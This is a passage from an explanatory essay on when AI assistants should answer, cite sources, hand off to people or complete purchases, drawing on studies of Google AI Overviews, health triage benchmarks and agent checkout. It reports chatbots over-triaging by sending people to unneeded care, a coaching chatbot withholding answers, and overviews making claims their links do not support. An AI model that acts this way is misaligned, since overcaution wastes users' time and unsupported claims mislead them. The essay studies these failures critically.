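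By this reasoning, a summary can replace a blog post for one reader but not for another, so the assistant can't decide from the topic alone. Reid also saw more lasting demand for personal expertise and in-depth research than for shallow reporting. She gave no figures, and Google has an obvious interest in telling publishers that good sites will keep their readers. Her examples are still a sensible starting point because they fit what the two kinds of reader are trying to do.

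### Whether citations give the user both

An assistant that gives both an answer and links still has to judge which serves the user better, because a linked page can contradict the answer, as it did in Moffatt's case. The New York Times commissioned an analysis from the AI start-up Oumi to find out how often links fail to support Google's AI Overviews.

Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI built to test models. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the hardest questions, and repeated them in February 2026, after the change to Gemini 3. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared each overview with the known answer. Oumi's own checking model, HallOumi++, then compared every claim in the overview with the linked passages.

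Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of questions with correct answers that their links didn't fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. The Times described the latter two figures as shares of correct answers, but Webb's breakdown shows that they are shares of all the questions Oumi could compare across both rounds, of which there were only 158.

| Result on the 158 shared questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
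|---|---|---|
| Correct, every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, at least one claim unsupported | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

The figures are about 42% and 60% as shares of only the correct answers. This correction doesn't change the Times's point that Google's answers became more accurate and harder to check at the same time.

"Fully supported" is a strict standard because a single unsupported claim makes an overview fail. In a larger February sample of 1,609 overviews, the average overview made about three claims, and the links supported 67% of all claims. Many overviews therefore answered the question correctly but failed on a detail it hadn't asked about. Such details can also be wrong. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions one overview that gave the correct age at which the baseball player Dick Drago died but the wrong date.

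In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Ortiz (2026) quotes a Google spokesperson who said the study had "serious holes". Google objects that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, that Oumi used one AI to grade another, and that the questions don't resemble real searches.

The complaint about wrong answers has some merit. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on a corrected version that Google made. But three points is a third of the 9% error rate, even though it is small compared with the 91% accuracy rate.

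Oumi checked its grader by hand on only 25 accurate overviews and found few mistakes. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier public version of the grader, HallOumi, on 100 statements. It was stricter than people, accepting 54% of the statements as supported compared with their 67%. If the newer version is also too strict, Oumi overstated how many claims lack support. That strictness would not easily explain the rise between October and February, though, because the same grader checked both rounds.

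For SimpleQA, OpenAI kept only questions that had caused at least one of its older models to make something up, so they are probably harder than most searches. But it left out questions whose answers change over time, such as whether Hulk Hogan is alive, and those are hard for AI Overviews. The 91% could therefore be too low or too high for ordinary use. Google has also changed the model since, starting with Gemini 3.5 in May 2026.

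Agnoli and colleagues found the same problem with health questions in September 2026. They sent Google 3,611 questions and, after correcting for the grader's strictness, estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that cited them (plausible range 45% to 69%). A fifth of all statements made factual claims with no citation. The problem looks smaller on general searches, where Xu and Iqbal found 11.0% of claims unsupported (*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026).

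An overview's score against doctors' criteria was unrelated to how well its links supported it. Overviews without links earned 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and those with links earned 39.2%. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may write mostly from what it learned in training and find links afterwards, though their study couldn't test this.

Even when the links are good, checking them takes time. The overviews averaged 283 words, and those with links cited an average of 8.5 sources. At 240 words a minute, the text takes just over a minute to read. Spending 30 seconds on each source would add more than four minutes, enough time to read a 1,000-word page from a health service instead.

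A single claim takes much less time to check than a long reply. If the answer is one date and the link opens at the sentence that contains it, the user can check it in a few seconds. An assistant can give the date with a citation and reasonably expect some people to look. When a careful user would have to verify most of a long reply, the assistant should link to the source first.

### Speed and over-reliance

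Many people don't check at all. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars by comparing cargo space with length. Some used a search engine, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that gave answers without links.

The people with the language model took 1.6 minutes per task, while the search group took 3.4. They were about as accurate on routine pairs (95% against 92%) and rated their tool higher (4.41 out of 5 against 3.10). For the last pair, the researchers chose a car for which the model often wrongly gave the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Only 47% of the model's users chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search group. Nobody who received a wrong figure asked about it again.

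If one task in ten were like the last pair, the language-model users would be right about 90.5% of the time and the search users about 92.4%. Most people choosing a film would accept a two-point loss in accuracy to halve the time, but a parent working out a dose should not.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and current assistants can usually search, but people still seem to accept what they read. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) gave 261 people a medical question, such as whether traction helps lower back pain, and a search page to research it. For some of them, the page opened with an AI overview that the researchers had set up to give the wrong answer.

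With links alone, 65.9% of people answered correctly, compared with 43.2% when the wrong overview appeared above the links. The people who saw the overview were just as confident. Both groups had the same kind of search results, but only 64% of those who saw the overview opened one, compared with 85% of those who had links alone.

A third group also had a chatbot that coached them in judging sources but refused to give the answer. This group did no better than the people with links alone, and 42% of its members opened a result. One told the coach, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you". People who want an answer may not accept coaching instead.

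Marking the doubtful parts of an answer worked better. In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues highlighted figures in red when the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. On the hard pair, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting and between 53% and 58% with it, mostly because they asked again. Some users took longer with the highlighting, but it showed them which figures to check. It can't help when the model gives a wrong figure a high probability, and more than four in ten people who saw it still chose the wrong car.

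### The case for answering

Most of these studies show what happens when an answer is wrong or badly sourced, but they offer less evidence on whether people would have done better without one. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* criticises Oumi's analysis for not testing whether the ordinary results would have led users to more correct answers. Agnoli and colleagues didn't test this either. They found that the top search results were slightly more credible than the cited pages, but they didn't score the content of those results against the doctors' criteria.

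Bink and colleagues never showed anyone a correct overview, so we can't tell from their experiment how much one would help. A third of the people given only links got the question wrong, which left plenty of room for improvement. Snippets, the short extracts under each search result, were about twice as likely to support only "yes" as only "no". Of the first clicks on snippets that clearly took one side, 97% were on snippets supporting "yes". This bias is serious when the right answer is "no", as it was for the traction question.

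Users can also go wrong by distrusting a chatbot's answers. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), some participants searched the web for every question and preferred what they found to the chatbot's reply. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected some of its wrong answers but also some correct ones, and did worse overall. *The Decision to Verify* also cites earlier research in which searching online made people more likely to believe misinformation.

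Web pages can also be unpleasant to use. Xu and Iqbal found display advertising on well over half of the pages that AI Overviews cited. A user who wants the time in Tokyo gains nothing from visiting a page where they have to close a cookie notice and scroll past two adverts. Reid is right that an assistant can replace that page.

The assistant should therefore compare its answer with the page the user would actually open. For a question about bereavement fares, that could be the airline's own policy, which deserves a high v. For a question about back pain, it might be a clinic's page selling traction, and a short answer that gives the findings of a careful medical review, with a link to the review, would serve the user better.

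## Handing off to a person or a transaction service

Some requests need a person or another service because neither an answer nor a web page can complete them. The assistant may lack competence, so somebody else is more likely to be right. It may lack authority, because only certain people are allowed to make the decision. Or it may be unable to take the action the request requires.

| | Medicine | Law | Customer service |
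|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks competence | Identifying a rash that a doctor would need to see and touch | Predicting whether an unusual clause would hold up in a local court | Finding a router fault that persists after every standard check |
| Lacks authority | Prescribing an antibiotic | Speaking for a client in court | Granting a refund outside the policy |
| Can't act | Setting a broken wrist | Filing a claim on a court website it can't log in to | Cancelling an order held by another company |

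A better model helps only with the first row. Even if Air Canada's chatbot had given Jake Moffatt, a bereaved passenger, the correct fare rule, it couldn't have made an exception for him. The best response would have been to state the rule and pass his request to staff who could make one. A correct answer is of little use to someone who needs a decision or an action, so the assistant should hand off even when it is sure of the answer.

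The other two rows depend on what the operator allows the assistant to do and which systems it can use. A shop can let its assistant approve refunds of up to $30, or give it access to the order system. If most transfers are about small refunds, either change would probably prevent more transfers than a more accurate model would.

In customer service, repeated requests are another sign that a person should step in. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, treated repeated prompts as a sign of difficulty in more than 84,000 conversations about money and health. But they also cite an earlier study of a virtual assistant in which people sometimes restated a request that the system had apparently understood. Repetition is therefore a good reason to offer a person, but a weaker reason to transfer the customer automatically. When a customer asks for a person outright,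 more troubleshooting mostly delays them.

### Comparing the assistant with whoever would take over

Researchers study the competence problem under the name "learning to defer", where "deferring" means passing the decision to an expert, not to a web page. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed the idea in 2018, and *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gave it a firmer mathematical basis.

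Learning to defer replaces the fixed price for declining in Chow's rule with the expert's own chance of error on the request at hand. Answering still costs 1 − p on average, where p is the assistant's chance of being right. If the expert is right with probability q and asking costs c, handing off costs (1 − q) + c. The assistant should hand off when

q − c ≥ p

Both probabilities are for this particular request, so the expert's overall record can be misleading. For example, an airline's assistant and staff might handle two kinds of question, with these invented figures.

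| Question | Share of requests | Assistant right | Staff right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds and exceptions | 80% | 85% | 95% |
| Baggage limits on partner airlines | 20% | 75% | 60% |

Overall, staff are right 88% of the time and the assistant 83%. If the operator looked only at these averages and ignored the cost of a transfer, it would send every question to staff, including baggage questions, which the assistant usually answers more accurately.

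A confidence threshold of 80% would be even worse. The assistant would keep the refund questions and hand off the baggage questions, and only 80% of travellers would get a right answer, fewer than if either the assistant or the staff had handled everything. If the assistant instead handed off only the kinds of question that staff answer more accurately, it would hand off refunds and keep baggage, and 91% would get a right answer. Staff are ten percentage points more accurate on refunds, so transferring a refund question is worthwhile as long as the wait is less than a tenth as bad for the traveller as a wrong answer.

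To train a system to make this comparison, a designer needs records of requests, the correct answers, and what the expert said each time. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the list of possible outputs and train the model to minimise

−ln P(correct answer) − e × ln P(defer)

where e is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. When the expert was wrong, the model can improve its score only by making the correct answer more likely. When the expert was right, making either output more likely helps. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best possible model under this score follows the rule above, with c at zero. They argue that Madras and colleagues' method lacked this guarantee and didn't let the model adapt to the expert.

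A simpler approach is to take the model as it is, estimate p and q separately, and compare them. Mozannar and Sontag object that the model then wastes capacity on cases the expert would handle anyway. In their example, the model can only separate classes with a straight line, and the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups. A model trained alone has to fit both groups and probably does badly on both, but one trained together with the deferral rule can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well. This matters less for a large language model, which is far more flexible than a model limited to a straight line. A company that rents its model also often has to estimate p and q separately.

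Estimating q is harder. The expert may know things that the assistant can't see, such as a patient's history, and the assistant has to predict when that knowledge will matter. Companies also tend to have staff answers only for the requests they transferred. Sending staff a small random sample of the other requests would show how well staff answer them.

Even a good estimate of q goes out of date. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) drops the usual assumption that the expert's ability never changes. At the airline, q for refund questions might fall after a policy change and rise again as staff learn the new rules.

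### Several experts, queues and opening hours

An assistant often has several places to send someone. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) suggests giving each expert an expected cost of

α × (1 − q) + β

where α is the cost of that expert's mistakes and β is a fixed charge for asking. The assistant picks the option with the lowest total, counting its own answer as one of them. A designer can also let β vary, adding the cost of waiting when the expert is busy or closed.

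Suppose someone asks whether to take a hay-fever tablet they forgot this morning. The figures are again invented, with α at 1.

| Option | Chance of being right | Cost of waiting, 5 pm | Total, 5 pm | Cost of waiting, 11 pm | Total, 11 pm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant answers | 80% | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Pharmacist | 95% | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Nurse phone line | 97% | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

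The pharmacist is the best choice at 5 pm, but by 11 pm the pharmacy has closed and the nurse line is best. If a long queue raised the penalty for waiting for the nurse to 0.20, the nurse line's total penalty would be 0.23, and the assistant should answer and suggest checking with the pharmacist in the morning. With chest pain, waiting is so dangerous that the ambulance service is the only sensible option at any hour.

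Each transfer also lengthens the queue for the next person, which a request-by-request calculation leaves out. If staff can take only a fifth of requests and all mistakes are equally serious, they should get the requests where q exceeds p by the most. These may not be the ones the assistant is least sure about, as the baggage questions show.

### Missed and needless referrals in health

A health assistant can fail to refer someone who needs care (under-triage) or refer someone who doesn't (over-triage). A missed emergency can kill the patient, while a needless visit wastes the patient's time and makes others wait longer.

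An evaluation has to count both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* used 50 cases, of which 25 needed an emergency department immediately. A program that sent everyone there would have missed no emergencies but been wrong about the other 25 cases. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, covers both errors because its items on emergency referrals include emergencies, non-emergencies, and situations that are emergencies only if a further fact is true.

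In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature it had developed alongside HealthBench. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or whether a relative had played down the symptoms.

ChatGPT Health missed 33 of 64 emergencies that had one clearly correct response, recommending a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of an emergency department. It also recommended too much care in 83 of 128 responses about problems people could safely watch at home, though it never sent those patients to an emergency department. In an extra test on strokes and other textbook emergencies, it missed none of 128.

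The 64 emergency responses covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The headline figure of 52% therefore mostly reflects responses about one asthma patient, described with and without test results.

The format of the test also mattered. Ramaswamy and colleagues made the chatbot choose one of four letters and didn't let it ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the same four emergency descriptions. With the original prompt, the models missed the emergency 17% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions as a patient might, the models missed it 50% of the time if they could reply freely and 21% if they had to reply with one letter.

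All the misses in the free replies recommended seeing a doctor the same day, which was too slow on the original scale. The format had the opposite effect in a separate experiment with another asthma description, where Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 replies when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could use its own words. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, so their results don't refute its errors on the asthma patient, but 52% is not a reliable estimate of its miss rate for emergencies in general.

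*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models each patient's story in stages and had them write their own replies. At each stage, the right response was either to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a routine appointment or recommend urgent care. The table shows results for four of the models when the prompt asked them to be brief, safe and action-oriented.

| Model | Missed care | Needless care | Missed urgent care |
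|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.5% | 56.9% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.8% | 48.0% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.8% | 35.0% | 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 63.7% | 14.6% | 37.3% |

Each percentage is a share of the cases where that error was possible. Without the instruction, GPT-5.5 missed 23.3% of the people who needed care and needlessly referred 43.1% of those who didn't. The instruction reduced missed care but increased needless referrals, so an operator who tracked only missed care would have seen a large improvement.

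Many of the needless referrals came too early. When the 11 models should have asked a question, they did so only about a third of the time, even with the instruction. In one example, a user writes only that they feel dizzy. ChatGPT's reply tells them to sit down, lists more than a dozen reasons to call an ambulance, goes through the harmless causes, and ends with its questions, which a dizzy person may not read far enough to see.

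These error rates are approximate. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and also coded the replies. The two human reviewers agreed with its coding 95% and 85% of the time.

Chatbots also tend to be too cautious about mental health. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that the chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%). Across all levels of urgency, the chatbots made 786 errors, and 97% of these overstated the urgency. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 missed emergencies, so handing off only low-confidence cases would have caught none. The test messages contained every relevant fact and were typically more than 500 words long, which made the task easier than a real conversation with someone in distress.

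### Whether users get and follow the right advice

In all these tests, the researchers supplied the facts and judged the reply. Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran a trial in which members of the public talked to the models themselves. The 1,298 participants, all in the UK, read a medical scenario, then said what might be wrong and where they would seek help. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would.

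On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. The models' skill at naming conditions was therefore mostly lost when people used them. The drop was smaller for level of care, where the models' own advice was already mediocre.

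Ramaswamy and colleagues cite research in which people left out symptoms and misapplied correct advice. An assistant can reduce omissions by asking about specific symptoms, as a nurse would. The models in the Oxford trial are old, and the participants were imagining an illness. Newer models would probably be better at choosing the level of care, but they still depend on what the user tells them.

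Products built for triage may do better. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) describes a study by Cotte and colleagues in which a dedicated symptom checker reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates from 8% to 29%. No study in the review reported a serious adverse event attributable to AI triage. The studies defined errors differently, and the one with the 2% rate may have used a stricter definition of a missed case.

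The review also shows that a referral doesn't always lead to a visit. In one study, 53% of the patients whom the tool classified as emergencies had no emergency department visit within 48 hours. Some may have gone elsewhere or recovered, but an operator who counted every referral as a success would not know whether they had. In another study, six of the ten people who received needlessly urgent advice meant to follow it.

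### What makes a hand-off work

The user has to be able to reach the person or service. A crisis line in another country is no help, and neither is a clinic that opens on Monday when the user needs it on Saturday. The assistant should check the user's location and the opening hours before it gives a number, and have a second option ready.

The assistant also has to offer the contact reliably. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on the case of a patient who had suicidal thoughts and a method in mind. It showed a banner linking to a crisis line in all 16 versions of the case. When the researchers added normal blood-test results, which have no bearing on suicide risk, the banner never appeared.

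The person taking over should know what has already happened. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* describes research at a Boston clinic, where 98 patients talked to a chatbot up to five days before an appointment. Doctors watched the conversations live and received the transcripts before the visit. Few services could supervise conversations that closely, but sending the transcript takes little effort.

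A customer-service agent usually needs only the order number, what the customer wants and what they have already tried. A short summary above the transcript saves the agent reading time. The customer should see both before the assistant sends them, because a mistake in the summary can mislead the agent and the transcript may include things the customer would rather not share.

People also need to know what to do while they wait. For the dizzy user, good advice was to sit down and not drive. Doctors use the term safety-netting for advice about which changes should make a patient seek help sooner. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, complete safety-netting appeared in 73% of ChatGPT's replies where it was relevant, 63% of Gemini's and 50% of those from Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. Complete crisis responses were much rarer, at 12 out of 30 for ChatGPT, 8 for Gemini and 4 for Doubao.

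Users may also resist a referral. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested three health chatbots in South Africa, Kenya and India with simulated patients and found failures when the patients played down their symptoms. If a user with chest pain says it's probably nothing, the assistant should repeat the advice to call an ambulance and give the reason in one sentence.

Whoever receives the case should confirm that they have taken it over. A ticket number shows only that the request is in a queue. A company's own assistant can keep the case open until a member of staff accepts it, and try another route if nobody does. A general chatbot that gives out a phone number usually has no connection to the staff who answer it, so it can only ask whether the user got through.

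### Linking, preparing or completing a purchase

An assistant can help with a purchase by linking to the merchant, by preparing the order for the user to check, or by completing it. A link is enough for someone who wants to browse or compare sizes. Preparing the order saves typing and still leaves the decision with the user. Completing it saves the most time, but the assistant's mistakes then cost money.

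OpenAI has changed its approach to payments more than once. According to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026), OpenAI launched its Instant Checkout feature in autumn 2025 and soon moved away from it. By March 2026 it had instead redesigned how users find and compare products. It returned to payments on November 13, 2026, with ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa.

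Wallet is still a small launch. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, but only US adults who pay for the Pro plan and have an eligible card can use Wallet. It works through "dots", OpenAI's agents, which carry out tasks for users. OpenAI takes no cut of purchases for now.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, describes how a purchase works:

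1. The user adds a card once.
2. The agent prepares an order, and the user reviews the items, the total and the card.
3. The user approves the purchase with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint, which creates a record of what they allowed.
4. The payment network issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date. The agent and the merchant never see the real card details.

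The agent completes the purchase only after the user has checked it. OpenAI expects that people will eventually hand purchases over to it entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods.

Checking an order before it is placed is worth more when the user can't undo the purchase. Suppose the agent gets 2% of orders wrong and a half-minute check catches three-quarters of those mistakes. On a $150 nonrefundable flight, the check saves $2.25 on average. On a pack of batteries with free returns, where a wrong order causes perhaps $2 worth of trouble, it saves three cents. A spending limit alone isn't enough, since a $60 concert ticket that can't be returned is riskier than a $200 coat with free returns. A sensible rule would let the agent buy the batteries without asking but have it check with the user before buying the ticket.

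The agent also needs permission for the purchase itself. Someone who asks it to find flights to Rome hasn't asked it to book one. If the price or date changes after the user approves, the agent should ask again.

Responsibility for errors is less clear. Constantin reports that merchants keep control of pricing, delivery, returns and customer service, so a user with a late parcel still has to contact the shop. The usual card protections still apply to eligible disputes, such as a defective item, but they may not help someone who approved a flight the agent had picked for the wrong day. The approval record would be useful if the agent bought something the user hadn't allowed, but in the flight example it would show that the user agreed to the mistake. The ruling in Moffatt's case doesn't settle who pays when one company's agent makes a mistake on another company's site.

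Merchants can also refuse to sell to agents. United Airlines said in November 2026 that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its platform. Other merchants' fraud systems may decline or cancel a legitimate purchase because an agent made it. An assistant should find out whether the merchant accepts agents before it asks the user for sizes, dates and addresses. If the merchant doesn't, the assistant can still give a link and a list of what to select. When it buys something, it should wait for the merchant's confirmation before telling the user the order has gone through.

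## Turning the judgement into a rule the system follows

Once designers know roughly what an answer, a source and a hand-off are worth, they have to turn that judgement into a rule the system can apply to every request. They can let the system learn from users' behaviour when an answer is welcome, write fixed rules for sensitive subjects, or give the model written instructions and let it decide. Google uses the first two methods for AI Overviews, while chatbots depend more on written instructions.

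### Learning from what users do

In March 2025, Google gave two conditions for showing an AI Overview. The overview should add something to what people would get from Search without it, and Google's systems should have high confidence in its quality. These conditions are fairly close to the formula for answering. The ordinary search results are the alternative, whose value is v, and confidence in the response is p. Google accounts for L, the loss from a wrong answer, mainly through separate limits on sensitive subjects.

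Google learns where overviews are useful partly by trying them. Search Engine Journal's *Google* reports that Robby Stein, a vice-president of product at Google Search, described the process in a CNN interview around the start of 2026. People who search for an athlete's name typically want photos, biographical details and links to social media. If the system tries an overview for these searches and nobody clicks on, engages with or values it, the system stops showing one. Stein said overviews also often don't appear for short questions or searches for a particular website, because they don't help.

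A learned trigger can catch cases a designer would miss. For example, people may ignore a short biography shown in response to an athlete's name, even though the name looks like a request for information. Brenes and colleagues found that hand-written rules do badly on names. A learned trigger also covers far more types of query than anyone could list.

But engagement is an imperfect measure of benefit, since satisfied users often leave without clicking. Stein said Google looks at "lots of metrics", so the system probably doesn't rely on clicks alone. Still, it is hard to tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one using any measure of users' behaviour. In the experiment by Bink and colleagues, people who saw a wrong overview were as confident as those who saw only links, so their behaviour would have given the operator little warning.

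Suppose an operator keeps overviews for any type of query where at least 20% of users engage with them. Only 5% engage with overviews that give film running times, although 98% of those answers are right. For one type of medical question, 30% engage because worried people read on, although only 90% of the answers are right. With the values used earlier for casual and medical questions, a film answer is worth 0.96 on average and a link 0.6, while a medical answer is worth 0 and a link 0.7. This rule would therefore remove the film overviews, even though they are worth more than a link, and keep the medical ones, which are worth less.

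What counts as a click also matters. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overview Links Taking You To AI Mode Over Web Pages*, reported in September that some ordinary-looking links at the bottom of Google's AI Overviews lead to follow-up questions in AI Mode. An operator that counted those clicks with website visits would mix people who found a source with people who were still asking questions.

In the same interview, Stein said Google counts it as a "loss" when an AI answer mixes up information, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Integrates Core Search Signals Into AI Experiences* (2026). But a person or system has to notice the mix-up before Google can count it.

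Google has also said that people who use AI Overviews search more and are more satisfied with their results. It gave no figures, and people who like searching may just see more overviews. A randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, which Xu and Iqbal cite, avoids that problem. It found that overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches without a click by 33%, with no improvement in users' reported satisfaction. This suggests that a trigger tuned to engagement may not benefit users much.

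A system that stops showing overviews for a type of query also stops collecting evidence about how well they work there. It needs to try them again occasionally, especially after a change of model, or it will keep withholding them because of the failures of a model it no longer uses.

### What the trigger does in practice

Google doesn't publish the criteria behind the trigger, so outsiders have to infer them from the results. Each day between March 13 and April 21, 2026, Xu and Iqbal collected trending US searches across 19 topics from Google Trends and ran each one in a fresh browser with no history. Of 55,393 queries, 7,583 (13.7%) produced an overview.

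The form of the query made a large difference.

| Type of query | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|
| Starts with "how" | 84.3% |
| Starts with "why" | 73.4% |
| Starts with "who" | 47.9% |
| Starts with "did" | 39.8% |
| All questions | 64.7% |
| All other queries | 9.5% |
| Other queries, two words long | 3.4% |
| Other queries, six or more words long | 38.7% |

The low rate for two-word queries fits Stein's account, since many were probably names. Open questions got overviews more often than closed ones. This is roughly what Google said it wanted, because a summary of several web pages saves more work on a "why" question than on a "who" question.

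The 13.7% is weak evidence about Google searches in general, because trending searches are unusual by definition. More than half of these were about sport, and fewer than 8% were questions. If a quarter had been questions, the same rates would have produced overviews for about 23% of the searches.

Xu and Iqbal suspect that people who type full questions know less about the subject and rely more on the reply. If so, the users least able to spot a mistake are the most likely to see an overview. Xu and Iqbal had no data on who was searching, so this worry is plausible but untested. An operator could check it with a survey.

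The audit also rated the sites that overviews cite, using a credibility score from 0 to 1 that combines expert and public ratings of news sites. Cited pages averaged 0.732, and first-page search results averaged 0.645. Social media, video and forum sites made up 14.2% of the citations and 41.4% of the first-page links. An earlier study by Aral and colleagues found that overviews cite less credible sites than traditional search returns, but it used a coarser rating. The newer result is probably the better guide, although the score covered only 60.5% of the citations and 51.8% of the first-page links.

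Nearly 30% of the cited sites didn't appear on the first page. Those citations scored slightly higher than the rest, so the difference isn't a sign of poor sources. But an operator can't estimate v from the cited pages alone, because many users would have read something else without the overview.

The credibility of an overview's sources had almost no correlation with whether its claims were supported (0.045). Xu and Iqbal had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the cited pages. The cited pages supported about 89% of the claims, didn't mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with one another about 1.4%. The average overview made about 13 claims, so only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim.

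The true share of unsupported claims could be well below 11%. The researchers couldn't read social media and video pages, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share would fall to about 5.3%. Some claims about live temperatures may also have been marked unsupported because the forecasts changed before the researchers downloaded the pages. On the other hand, Grok may have missed some unsupported claims. People checked 40 of the claims it had marked as supported and found that two had been marked too generously, but 40 is a small sample of a group containing 89% of all claims.

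Health did best of all the topics, with support for 94.8% of claims. Agnoli and colleagues' estimate for health statements was much lower, at 56.7%. The gap is probably partly because Xu and Iqbal counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview backed it up, while Agnoli and colleagues looked at the pages cited for that statement. The audit also included only 74 health overviews, and people who search for trending health news may ask different questions from people with a symptom.

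The audit measured what publishers stood to lose but not their actual losses. At least 50.6% of the cited pages carried display advertising, which earns money only when people visit. This figure counts the unread social media and video pages as having no adverts. If all of them had adverts, the share would be about 65%.

Xu and Iqbal cite other work that estimates lost visits. One study found that overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. In a trade survey of premium publishers, the median fall in visits from Google Search was 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with the year before. The music site Stereogum blamed overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue. The survey and the Stereogum case can't separate the effect of overviews from other changes, so the Wikipedia estimate and the field experiment deserve more weight.

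A trigger trained only on users' behaviour does not account for any of this. An operator who cares about keeping good sources in business has to add that goal deliberately. The audit suggests a practical reason to do so, since overviews need those pages as source material.

### Checking the reply and placing the links

After the trigger allows an overview, the system still has to write one that its sources support. In November 2026, Google published *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, a guide for website owners. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, sets out the process it describes:

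1. Google's systems examine the ranked search results to make sure they are relevant to the query.
2. The systems give the model snippets from those pages. The model may also run related searches on different parts of the question.
3. The model writes a response from what it has found, then cites and links to pages that support it. Google calls this corroboration.
4. The systems choose which links to show and how, weighing relevance and quality against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources.

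Checking relevance before writing is sensible, because a system that finds nothing useful can stop before it drafts a reply it would have to discard. The use of snippets is more worrying. A snippet from an airline's fare policy might describe the bereavement discount but omit a later sentence that rules out refunds after travel. The corroboration step should catch unsupported claims, but the audit found many that got through. The audit predates the guide by several months, so Google may have improved the process since.

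Google can also make sources easier to reach without withholding the overview. On October 15, 2026, it announced more links within the text of AI Overviews and AI Mode responses. *Google AI Mode and AI Overview updates work to elevate links* (Li, 2026) quotes Google's promise that links would appear "higher up in responses more frequently". *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Google also said it would explain why the links matter and add thumbnails to the links at the end. Google was also testing a section for official websites at the top of AI Mode responses, similar to the card that now appears for Apple.

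Data published nearly six weeks later suggested the opposite. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Pushing Links In AI Overviews Further Down The AI-Generated Answer* that the first link in the text fell in the first third of an overview about 50% of the time, down from more than 75%. The earlier figure dates from "a few months ago", so some of the drop may have come before the announcement. An overview can also contain more links even if the first one appears later. But if Google has kept its promise, the first link should start appearing earlier before long, and so far it hasn't.

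The position of the link to the official source matters because many people stop reading early. A link in the first sentence makes a reply work almost like a deferral, while one that comes after 200 words mostly helps people who already doubt the answer.

### Fixed rules for sensitive subjects

Some subjects are too dangerous for trial and error. For example, designers can't responsibly test AI summaries by showing them to people searching for ways to harm themselves and measuring who engages. Google says it tries to keep AI Overviews off highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics. AI Mode uses older Search systems to detect when someone may be in a vulnerable situation. In those cases, Google aims to show links and existing search features instead of a written reply.

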